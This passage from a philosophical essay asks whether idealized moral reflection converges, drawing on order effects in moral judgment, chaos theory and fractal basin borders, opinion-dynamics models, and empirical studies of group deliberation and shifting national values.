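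We could also specify the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Slavny and colleagues' "directed" version of reflective equilibrium, which gives a sequence for considering cases. A fixed sequence would make the outcome definite, but the outcome's authority would depend on the reasons for choosing that sequence over others.

Someone might instead average over all the orders. Twenty arguments can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so nobody could carry this out, though it might still serve as a definition. McPherson uses chess to explain why such an ideal may be a poor guide. A player with no computational limits could play perfectly by considering every possible line, but an ordinary player who tried this would play much worse than usual.

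The average can also be a bad definition. For the weight of a fish's pain, the average of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, which neither order produces and which conflicts with an argument that Ruth accepts. A majority vote among the orders also fails for the claims about angling. If Ruth accepts whatever fits her existing beliefs, she rejects whichever claim comes last, so she rejects each claim in two of the six possible orders and accepts it in the other four. Every claim therefore gets a two-thirds majority, but the three together are inconsistent.

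The most cautious reply is to keep only the conclusions that every order yields. Both orders in the table give the fish's pain a weight of at least 0.2, so Ruth could conclude that it matters somewhat, although this agreement disappears if she applies A once more. No claim about angling holds under every order. She would have to leave questions about angling open or choose among the end states, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests people may have to do when their idealizations diverge. This reply resembles Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Its usefulness depends on how much the orders agree, which we can't learn from the objection alone.

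### Living every possible life

The same problem arises for theories of what is good for a person. On a full-information account, such as the one Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s, a person's good depends on what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each life open to her would be like. David Sobel (1994), Connie Rosati (1995) and Don Loeb (1995) argued that it may be impossible for any single person to have this kind of knowledge in a neutral way.

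Suppose Ruth could become a concert pianist or run a farm on a remote island. Descriptions may not be enough to tell her what these lives are like, so we imagine her living both before she chooses. The island may seem empty to her after thirty years among musicians, but if she goes there first, the concert halls may seem noisy and vain. The first life changes how she experiences the second, and the theory gives no reason to start with either.

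Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives. A woman who grows up in a closed religious community and never doubts that everyone should live as she does has an experience that Ruth can't have after living twenty other lives. Ruth could follow the same daily routine, but she would remember that other people live differently.

Sobel considered amnesia as a possible remedy. Ruth lives each life from the same starting point and forgets it before the next begins, so that one life doesn't affect how she experiences another. She recovers all the memories at the end. However, Rosati's argument also applies to whoever compares the memories, because that person must have some character, which will make her more receptive to some lives than to others.

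The fish example also shows a drawback of amnesia. Suppose Ruth responds to A and B separately, each time from 0.4, and then adds the two changes. A lowers her weight by 0.4 and B raises it by 0.2, so she ends at 0.2 in either order. But this procedure leaves out how one argument can change the effect of another. With three studies like B instead of one, she would end at 0.6. Yet if she considered the three studies together before A, they would raise her weight from 0.4 to 1, and A would then give her no reason to lower it. Responding to each argument separately removes the effect of order by preventing Ruth from seeing one argument in the light of another, which is a large part of reflection.

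A defender of full information can again keep only the comparisons that hold in every order. Ruth would probably prefer either life to one of constant pain, whatever order she experienced them in. She could learn from such comparisons which lives to avoid, but perhaps not whether to become a pianist or a farmer, and people usually want advice on choices like that.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

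These objections assume that order has a substantial effect on human moral thinking. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether order affects professional philosophers. Some philosophers had argued that experiments on laypeople reveal little about trained experts, which is known as the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work as a pioneering test of this defence.

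In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two other groups trolley problems, cases of moral luck (such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone), and pairs that contrast doing harm with allowing it (such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer her one's own). Reversing the order of the cases shifted all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

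Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which he pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

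| | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

The rating of Switch shifted by 0.62 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Push and Drop shifted less, by 0.18 and 0.31. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to carry some of their disapproval over to Switch, while seeing Switch first did less to soften judgments of Push.

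Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference. They did so even though 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the experiment shifted no less than the others. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into this contrast, because they made many comparisons and the difference was not statistically significant.

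They also asked half of the participants to reflect. This group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and was told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

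Order also influenced choices between rescue programmes. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers who saw such a scenario first, 79% chose the gamble when the description counted deaths and 32% when it counted people saved. The figures for other academics were similar, at 83% and 43%. When the philosophers then saw a second scenario with the opposite wording, their choices moved towards those typical of the first wording.

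Later, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) also found several familiar biases in expert ethicists, though the ethicists did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who sees Switch first rates it before seeing Push, and comparing the two may then teach her something about Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask her to rate Switch again after seeing Push, so we can't tell whether people who had seen both cases would have come to agree once they looked back.

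The experiments show that judgments shift with order within one session, and that training doesn't prevent it. They can't show that the shift would survive long reflection. Even the group asked to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, and an effect that arises in two minutes might be gone the next day. Schwitzgebel has told critics that he and Cushman think philosophers' opinions are unstable and may move in opposite directions on different occasions, and that they don't claim one session changes those opinions permanently.

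Instability of that kind is a different problem from path dependence. If Ruth's opinion of Switch follows whatever case she read that morning, the order of earlier cases stops mattering, much as the starting state does in a Markov chain, but her opinion never settles. Order can determine her end state only if something preserves an early shift. A principle could do this, since she might adopt it because of how she happened to judge two cases one day and still be applying it years later.

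The evidence that order affects which principles people endorse is weaker than the evidence that it affects their judgments about cases. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could be chance and was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The later experiment doesn't rule out the earlier result, because only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones and unfamiliar with the earlier research. The 2015 experiment did find that the choice of cases can affect principles. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

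McPherson's claim that different sequences of reflection would lead to very different theories is, for now, a plausible extrapolation from much shorter experiments. To test it more directly, researchers would have to give people the same arguments in opposite orders, let them reconsider for months or years, and check whether the groups still differed.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can also reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that wide reflection includes psychology, so a person would learn about order effects and could compensate for them. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers who knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them. But participants had no time limit and typically spent only about a minute on each of these scenarios, and nobody told them which way the order had pushed them. Ruth could take longer, work through a pair of cases in both orders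 and compare her answers. She would find it much harder to correct for the order in which she met the arguments that shaped her principles over thirty years, since she probably can't remember it and has no record of what she would have thought otherwise.

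## Chaotic sensitivity to small differences

Suppose two copies of Ruth hear the same arguments in the same order, but one starts out very slightly surer than the other that eating meat is wrong. This difference would fade under a contraction, but under a chaotic rule it would grow until the two copies' views on a given day were unrelated.

### What counts as chaos

A chaotic rule makes small differences grow exponentially while keeping all states within bounds. If two states start a tiny distance d apart, after t steps they are about d × e^(λt) apart, until the gap is as large as the bounds allow. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average growth rate of small gaps. Neighbouring states separate if λ is positive and come together if it is negative.

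The bounds matter because the rule x' = 1.1x also separates any two starting points exponentially, but only by sending both to infinity in an orderly way. A chaotic rule has to stretch small gaps and also fold the states back on themselves to keep them in a limited range. The rule involves no chance, so two exactly equal states stay equal forever.

Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, point out that chaos still has no generally accepted definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), scientists usually look for a positive Lyapunov exponent, while mathematicians often prefer Robert Devaney's definition, which doesn't involve growth rates, and each definition has counterexamples.

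A system can have several basins of attraction without being chaotic, and the toy map from the beginning, which has two attractors, is an example. The distance between starting points of 0.000001 and −0.000001 does grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, as differences in a relevant direction do in renormalization. But this happens only near 0, and any two people who start on the same side of 0 end up with the same view.

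Hunt and Ott's definition of chaos separates the two cases. It takes the rate at which a rule stretches gaps between states inside a region and subtracts the rate at which states leave that region. If the result is positive, there is chaos. In a small region around 0, the toy map stretches gaps by a factor of 1.5 per step, and the number of states still in the region falls by the same factor, so the two rates cancel and there is no chaos.

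### A chaotic rule worked through

Let x be how wrong Ruth thinks it is to eat meat, from 0 (perfectly fine) to 1 (gravely wrong), and let each year of reflection follow the logistic map:

x' = 4x(1 − x)

When she sees almost nothing wrong with it, each year of reflection makes her nearly four times as worried. When she is close to 1, she reacts against her own severity and swings back towards 0. Nobody has evidence that people reflect this way. The map is useful because mathematicians can solve it exactly.

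Here are two copies of Ruth who start one millionth apart:

| Year | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

After twenty years one of them thinks eating meat is gravely wrong and the other thinks it is fine.

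Each year multiplies a small gap by |4 − 8x|. This factor is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1, and less than 1 when x is between 0.375 and 0.625, so in some years the copies move closer together. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor, which for the logistic map is ln 2. The gap therefore doubles each year on average, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Measuring Ruth's starting view a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten years.

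How often she holds each view is much easier to predict. Over a long time, the share of years in which her view is below x is (2/π) × arcsin √x. She spends about 20% of years below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. These figures are the same for almost every starting view. Exceptions include 0.75, which is a fixed point, and 0.5, which goes to 1 and then to 0 and stays there. A tiny change in the starting view can remove the exception, since someone who starts at 0.750001 drifts away from 0.75 within about twenty years.

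So a person's moral view on a given date could be unpredictable even if we know the range of her views and how often she holds each one. Ruth's opinions about meat were similarly unpredictable in the Markov chain, but that was due to chance. Here the person's view in year 1,000 is fully determined by her view today, but to calculate it we would need to know today's view to about 300 decimal places.

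This makes it hard to say what Ruth would value after long reflection. Picking her view on a particular date would be arbitrary. Her average view is 0.5, but she is within 0.05 of it in only about 6% of years.

How much this matters depends on how widely her views range. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.6, the map is still chaotic, but her view alternates between a low band from 0.32 to 0.60 and a high band from 0.79 to 0.90. We could predict which band her view would be in, but not her exact view far ahead. If reflection were chaotic only within a narrow band, we could describe her idealized values well enough for most purposes.

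Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 30% of the runs, they announce a 30% chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this practice that the unpredictability of chaotic systems is a myth. A forecaster of moral views could use the same method, though she would also need a good model. She would trust a prediction if nearly all the runs agreed and report a spread of views if they didn't.

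### The universal route to chaos

Write the logistic map as x' = ax(1 − x) and raise a slowly. For values of a between 1 and 3, the view settles at a single fixed point. Above 3 it alternates between two values, then among four, then eight, and so on. Each doubling comes sooner than the last:

| Length of the cycle | Begins at a = | Range of a, compared with the next cycle's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0000 | 4.75 times as wide |
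| 4 | 3.4495 | 4.66 times as wide |
| 8 | 3.5441 | 4.67 times as wide |
| 16 | 3.5644 | 4.67 times as wide |

The doublings accumulate at about 3.56995, where chaos begins. Above that, most values of a give chaos, but regular cycles return in some intervals.

In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that the ratio in the last column approaches 4.669 for a large class of rules, whatever their formulas. The main requirement is that the graph of the rule has a single smooth hump, shaped like a parabola at its top. Renormalization explains why. Applying a rule twice and rescaling the result gives another rule of the same kind, and repeating this operation leads to a fixed point. The number 4.669 is the eigenvalue of the one relevant direction at that fixed point.

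The toy map belongs to the same class, because its graph has one such hump on the positive side. Let r, the person's willingness to revise her view, again take the place of the factor 1/2:

x' = x + r × x(1 − x²)

With the original r = 0.5, her conviction settles. When r is above 1, she overshoots, and her conviction alternates between too strong and too weak. As r increases further, the length of this cycle doubles repeatedly until chaos begins at about 1.3. From there up to about 1.6, the strength of her conviction can vary chaotically, but she never changes sides. At r = 2, she does change sides. Starting from a faint leaning of 0.1, she moves to 0.30, 0.84, 1.33, −0.74, −1.41 and then 1.37. Small differences in conviction triple at each step on average.

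Universality and chaos are therefore compatible. Rules with different formulas become chaotic in the same way, with the same constant, even though nobody can predict the moral views that a person following any of them will hold in the distant future. Two people whose reflection belonged to this universality class might share no moral views.

### Fractal borders between basins

A rule can also be chaotic and have several basins. *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) describes a rule that stretches a rectangle of states and folds it into an S. A simplified version shows what happens to the border between basins.

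Suppose Ruth will end up either opposing meat or accepting it, and a number between 0 and 1 describes her current position. Divide this range into seven equal strips. If she is in strip 1 or 5, the next round of reflection settles her on opposing meat. If she is in strip 3 or 7, it settles her on accepting it. In strips 2, 4 and 6 she stays undecided, and her new position is her relative place within the strip, so the round stretches the strip to the full range. The following round applies the same rule to her new position.

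Starting from 0.15, she ends up opposing meat. From 0.17 and 0.21 she accepts it, from 0.23 she opposes it, and from 0.27 she accepts it again. Every undecided strip contains the same seven-part pattern at a smaller scale, so the border between the two basins is a fractal.

Only 0.02% of starting points are still undecided after ten rounds. Both end states are ordinary fixed points, so chaos in a system like this affects people only while they are undecided. The system is still chaotic by Hunt and Ott's measure, because each round stretches small differences by a factor of 7 while the undecided share falls only by a factor of 7/3. The difference between the two exponential rates is ln 3, which is positive.

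Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) worked out how much such borders limit prediction. If we know each person's starting point only to within an error ε, the outcome is uncertain for anyone closer than ε to a border, because she might have started on either side of it. The share of starting points with uncertain outcomes is proportional to ε^α, where α is 1 for a smooth border and approaches 0 as the border becomes more intricate.

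| α | How much finer our knowledge must be to make the uncertain share ten times smaller |
|---|---|
| 1 (smooth border) | 10 times |
| 0.44 (the seven strips) | about 200 times |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times |

With α = 0.2, knowing everyone's starting point ten times more precisely removes only 37% of the uncertain cases.

Suppose again that an AI surveys people to predict where their reflection would lead. The error of a random survey shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. In Galam's voting model the border is a single point, so a hundred times as many respondents would cut the uncertain cases to a tenth. If the border were fractal with α = 0.2, the same reduction would take ten billion times as many respondents, which is more people than are alive.

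McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal borders should be common in typical dynamical systems. In some systems, outcomes are even harder to predict than in the seven strips. Aguirre and colleagues describe systems in which three or more basins share one border, so a starting point near it might lead to any of them. They also describe "riddled" basins, in which every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Riddled basins arise only in systems with a special symmetry. None of this work concerns values, and the systems physicists consider typical may have little in common with a person thinking about promises.

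### Whether moral reflection is chaotic

Nobody appears to have measured whether small differences between people's values grow exponentially as they reflect, but there are a few guesses and some indirectly relevant results.

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith was asked, in response to his essay on idealized values, whether people's reflection would converge. He replied that this was an empirical matter, but guessed that individual deliberators would show "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions". In the essay he imagines a man whose plan for working out his values depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or the order in which he read some books.

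This guess may well be right even if reflection isn't chaotic. On the toy map with r = 0.5, two people who start on either side of 0 end up with opposite convictions, and breakfast could easily decide which side a person starts on. Carlsmith's guess is about how much the outcome varies, while chaos is about how the variation grows and a fractal border is about where it occurs. If a person had several basins with smooth borders, small differences would change her conclusions only on a few questions where she was nearly undecided.

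A post on an AI safety forum goes further, proposing that moral thinking has two strange attractors, which are attractors with a fractal shape, on which movement is usually chaotic. One consists of love, truthfulness, courage and similar virtues, and the other of their distortions, such as selfishness and deceit. The post expresses the hope that developers can train AI systems to settle deep in the good basin, where they would need less monitoring, and insists that the attractors are a structural claim, not a metaphor.

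The post contains no update rule and no measurement, and two of its arguments are weak. The author notes that the same strange attractor appears in weather models, fluids and electronic circuits, and infers that moral attractors would not depend on what a mind is made of. But those systems share an attractor because the same equations describe them, and nobody has equations for moral thought. The author also thinks we can find the border between the basins by looking for where each virtue turns into its distortion, as when justice begins to resemble vengeance. That assumes the border is smooth, but if there is chaos near it, it may well be fractal, and then no smooth line separates the basins.

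The evidence from models mostly suggests that moral reflection isn't chaotic, but it is weak. The reflective-equilibrium model can't be chaotic, because each change raises the agent's score and the process has to stop. In Perez and colleagues' chains of rewritten texts, differences in features such as rudeness and length shrank. But the texts started out quite different, and a chaotic process can shrink large differences in a few overall features while small differences in content grow. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found show that different inputs change people's judgments, which would happen under nearly any update rule, chaotic or not.

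The toy map becomes chaotic only if a person revises her views so strongly that she repeatedly overshoots the view she is heading for. Someone who leaves a strict religious community, rejects all of its rules and later takes some of them back has overshot once. If most people revise their moral views in small steps, they resemble the toy map with a low r. But a real state of values has many parts, and chaos might arise from their influence on one another even if each part changed slowly.

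### How to test for it

A direct test needs repeated runs from nearly equal starting points. Ruth can't go back and reflect again from a slightly different start, and pairs of people who give the same answers in a survey still differ in countless other ways. Language models are easier to test because researchers can copy them. They could give two copies the same description of a person's values, with one conviction slightly altered for the second copy, then let both reflect for many rounds and measure how much their values differ after each round. The result might not hold for people.

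Both copies must receive the same arguments in the same order. If they read different books and drift apart, the books alone may explain the drift. Hunt and Ott stress that when outside events drive a system, the question is whether its response to one particular series of events is chaotic, regardless of whether the events themselves are. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so researchers would also have to run copies that start out identical. Only drift beyond what those copies show could come from the altered conviction.

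The test also needs a distance between states of values. As with Ruth and her sister, that distance depends on how much weight each attitude gets, but this matters less for chaos. Hunt and Ott note that their measure stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, so researchers who weight attitudes differently should still agree about whether there is chaos. Leaving out an attitude is a bigger problem, because gaps may be growing in the part of the state that nobody records.

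The distance measure also has to be fine-grained. On a seven-point scale, the smallest gap between two different answers is 1 and the largest is 6, so the gap can double fewer than three times, which is too few to tell exponential growth from steady growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one can fit an exponential curve to any growth in uncertainty, and that simple tests may find chaos in data that are merely noisy.

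Testing for fractal borders requires only the end state of each run. Aguirre and colleagues describe the usual method, which runs many randomly chosen starts, each along with two neighbours a distance ε to either side. A start counts as uncertain if the three runs do not all reach the same end state. The share of uncertain starts is then measured again with a smaller ε. If 20% of the starts are uncertain at first and ε becomes ten times smaller, the share should fall to 2% for a smooth border but only to about 13% if α is 0.2.

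Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium could already supply part of this. He ran the process from every possible set of initial commitments for 30 sets of arguments, so someone could count how often changing a single commitment changes the end state. But with seven sentences, a single commitment is the smallest possible difference. Testing whether the uncertain share keeps falling as differences get smaller would require a much larger pool of sentences, or commitments that agents can hold more or less firmly.

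## People who reflect together

People form moral views in families, congregations and parliaments, where each person's opinion influences everyone else's reflection. We can treat such a group as a single system whose state contains the values of all its members. The members may end up agreeing, but what they agree on may still depend on the values each of them started with.

### Two sisters who average their views

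The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known model of this kind in 1974. In each round, every person replaces her view with an average of the group's views, weighted by how much she trusts each member, including herself.

Let a number from 0 to 1 stand for how wrong someone thinks it is to eat meat. Ruth gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and her sister's a weight of 0.2. Her sister gives Ruth's view 0.4 and her own 0.6. If Ruth starts at 0.9 and her sister at 0.3, they develop like this:

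| Round | Ruth | Her sister | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.690 | 0.015 |

Each round shrinks the gap to 40% of its size, so the sisters soon agree. Two thirds of Ruth's view plus one third of her sister's equals 0.7 in every round, because these trust weights keep the sum constant. The view they come to share must therefore be 0.7. Ruth's view counts twice as much because her sister trusts her twice as much as Ruth trusts her sister.

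If the sisters swap starting views, they agree on 0.5 instead. Averaging removes the difference between their views but preserves a weighted mean of their starting views. Every state in which they agree is a fixed point, so there are infinitely many possible end states.

The opposite can happen too, as in the Markov chain, where two people lost all trace of their first opinions but often went on disagreeing. We therefore need different measurements for agreement and forgetting. We measure agreement by how far apart people are at the end, and movement by how far each person has travelled, which is 0.2 for Ruth and 0.4 for her sister. To find out whether people's first opinions still matter, we have to compare several groups that began in different places. Someone who watched only one pair of sisters reach 0.7 could easily think that reflection leads everyone to 0.7.

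Larger groups also reach agreement under DeGroot's rule if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, and people give their own views some weight. If a family splits into two halves that trust only their own members, each half agrees on its own view. If two people each give all their weight to the other's view, they swap opinions forever.

It is less clear why anyone should follow the rule. After one round, the sisters have heard each other's views and have nothing new to report. Yet in the second round Ruth moves again, towards a view that now includes some of her own. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare accept that repeated averaging usually has no good justification as rational learning, but recommend the model because it is simple and useful. The model also keeps the trust weights constant, so nobody's meta-level values change, even if she finds out that the person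 she trusts most reasons badly.

### Listening only to people nearby

Real people often stop listening when someone's view is too far from their own. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), two groups independently turned this idea into models in 2000. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) uses one of these models to study when a group reaches consensus, splits into two camps or breaks into many. In each round, everyone takes the plain average of all the views within a fixed distance of her own, called the bound of confidence. Trust therefore depends on the state of the system, since two people whose views drift too far apart stop influencing each other.

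We can follow the rule by hand for a group of eleven people whose views are spread evenly at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

| Bound of confidence | Clusters at the end | Where they are (number of people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | everyone stays where she started |
| 0.14 | 3 | 0.21 (4), 0.50 (3), 0.79 (4) |
| 0.18 | 3 | 0.25 (5), 0.50 (1), 0.75 (5) |
| 0.24 | 1 | 0.50 (11) |

With a bound of 0.24, the group first gathers into two camps of five, with one person left at 0.5. She can hear both camps, and both can hear her. For several rounds she is the only link between them, and each camp moves towards her until the camps are close enough to hear each other. After eight rounds everyone agrees.

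If we remove her and run the process again with the other ten people, they end in two camps of five, at 0.21 and 0.79, and the camps no longer influence each other. So whether the group agrees can depend on a single member, although she never changes her own view.

Simulations have also shown that a mix of open-minded people (with wide bounds) and closed-minded people (with narrow bounds) can reach consensus even when neither type would do so alone. But raising the bound in the table from 0.14 to 0.18 gives no more agreement and leaves one person alone in the middle.

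Within a camp, most of the differences between members' starting views disappear, but which camp a person joins depends on her starting view, as on the toy map with two attractors.

### Agreeing on a constitution while disagreeing about everything else

DeGroot's sisters end with identical views, but citizens of a free country may not need that much agreement. Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons from their own worldview. He distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it. But he didn't try to show that such a consensus would form.

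Lohse (2024), in *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*, examined when it could, using an adapted version of Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium. His first, small-scale test used 17 sentences: four worldviews, twelve everyday moral judgments and one set of constitutional principles. Each worldview was randomly set to imply, contradict or have no bearing on each judgment. The simulated citizens began with opinions only about the judgments, then adjusted one sentence at a time until no such change improved their score.

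The simulations covered 70,000 runs and varied how the worldviews related to the constitutional principles. When all four worldviews implied the principles, citizens ended up accepting them in about 75% of runs. No citizens ended up accepting them when all four worldviews contradicted them or when all four did not address them.

The result for silent worldviews follows almost directly from the design. Citizens started with no opinions about politics, and their everyday judgments had no logical connection to the constitution, so a citizen whose worldview did not address the constitution had no reason to accept it. Lohse recognized this and proposed adding political judgments, such as a conviction that police should not arrest people for their opinions. A citizen could then accept the constitution because it explained that conviction, whatever her religion taught.

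Lohse's dissertation simulates whole artificial societies and separates two kinds of overlapping consensus, a global one that covers the entire society and a local one that covers only part of it. He found that a global consensus was possible only if the worldviews in public debate supported the constitution, while a local consensus required only that none of them contradicted it. The global result worries him because a government that took it literally might shut neutral worldviews out of public debate, which would be very illiberal. He suggests studying the parts of society that agree and trying to create the same conditions elsewhere.

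Like Freivogel's agents, these citizens never learn what anyone else has concluded. The model can therefore test whether a set of arguments allows justified agreement, but not whether discussion would produce it.

### What discussion does to people's views

Psychologists have studied real discussion since the 1960s and found that it often moves a group further in the direction it already favoured, an effect called group polarization. In a 1969 French experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they didn't. Afterwards the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

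In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested whether the same thing happens with contested political questions. They recruited 63 people in Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and put them into ten groups, most with six members from the same city. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

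Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and members of the same group became more alike. The conservatives had been close to neutral on the climate treaty, but after talking to one another they opposed it. The groups began with different views, so this design can detect whether the starting point matters, and here discussion increased the difference between the cities.

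The averaging models don't easily explain this. If everyone in a group has equal influence, averaging leaves the group's mean where it was. The mean can move towards an extreme only if the more extreme members have more influence, or if something besides averaging is going on. People in a like-minded group may hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, including some that are new to them. Or each of them may want to be seen as holding the group's values at least as firmly as the rest. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of 21 published articles found evidence for both explanations, with larger effects for the one based on arguments.

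Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give a different result. The organizers draw a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing materials and assign them to mixed small groups with trained moderators. Participants question experts from several sides and fill in confidential questionnaires before and after, but nobody asks them for a joint verdict. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without taking part. Republicans and Democrats moved substantially closer on many of the policies that had divided them most, and they felt more warmly toward each other.

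One weekend might have been a lucky case, so Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues pooled 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They looked for three distortions: groups becoming uniform, moving towards the nearer extreme, or adopting the opinions of their more socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these, though groups did tend slightly towards the middle.

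The Colorado groups and the deliberative polls differed in several ways, so we can't say which difference mattered most. A mixed group hears arguments from both sides, which fits Isenberg's finding, but the moderators, the briefing materials and the absence of a verdict may matter too. In the terms used here, the polls change the update rule, and people's views after such a weekend plausibly depend on the organizers' choices, such as which experts to invite.

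Neither experiment shows where people would settle. A deliberative poll measures how far people move in a few days and whether they end up closer together. If two groups with opposite leanings both moved halfway to the centre, half of their starting difference would remain. Researchers would have to bring the same people back many times to find out whether it eventually disappears.

### Agreement without reflection

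People can also agree because one of them is famous or because disagreeing is unpleasant. DeGroot's model makes the effect of status easy to calculate. Suppose a thousand people each give a weight of 0.1 to a celebrity and split the remaining 0.9 equally among the thousand. The celebrity gives 0.9 to her own view and 0.1 to the average of everyone else's. The consensus is then half the celebrity's starting view and half the average starting view of the others. Her share would be the same with a million followers. If she never listened to anyone, the consensus would be her starting view.

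Each follower gives the celebrity only a tenth of the weight. Her influence comes from repetition, because her view also reaches each follower through all the others, who have already moved towards it.

For factual questions, this can do harm. If everyone starts with an independent guess, the average of a thousand guesses is usually accurate, and a consensus that is half one person's guess wastes most of that information. With values, it is harder to say what has gone wrong, because people may trust the celebrity for having thought carefully about morality. The model's weights don't show why people trust her, so the mathematics is the same whether they admire her arguments or her films.

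Social pressure can make people say they agree when they don't. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with it about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers down privately. Recording only the spoken answers would have overstated how much the students agreed with the group.

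The pressure to conform could well be greater on moral questions because they have no obvious answer, and it may also change what people privately believe. Someone who repeats her community's view for twenty years may come to believe it sincerely. Galam's majority rule is the extreme case, in which arguments play no part.

Lohse gives the example of a society divided between religious zealots, who want to kill anyone who resists conversion, and atheists who ignore their rules. He thinks that a group on either side might use propaganda and an authoritarian state to create a consensus. But people would then hold their beliefs because of the propaganda, and the consensus would not be justified. A defender of idealized values would give no weight to this agreement itself. She would need to know how people reached it, which a survey of their final opinions would not show.

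Researchers can partly test whether a view came from pressure by asking people privately, as Asch did, and asking again months after the group has dispersed. They can also hide who made each argument and see whether people still find it persuasive. If a view survives these tests, pressure is a less likely explanation, although a habit that began with pressure could survive them too.

### Whether national values are converging

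The longest records of changing values come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. In an analysis published in 2024, the psychologists Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured how far apart the national averages were on 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the survey. Variation between countries rose by 28% between 1981 and 2022, according to the summary of their result in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026).

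The increase was largest for questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Variation in how justifiable people consider homosexuality rose by 141%, and variation in whether they think children should learn obedience rose by 42%. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

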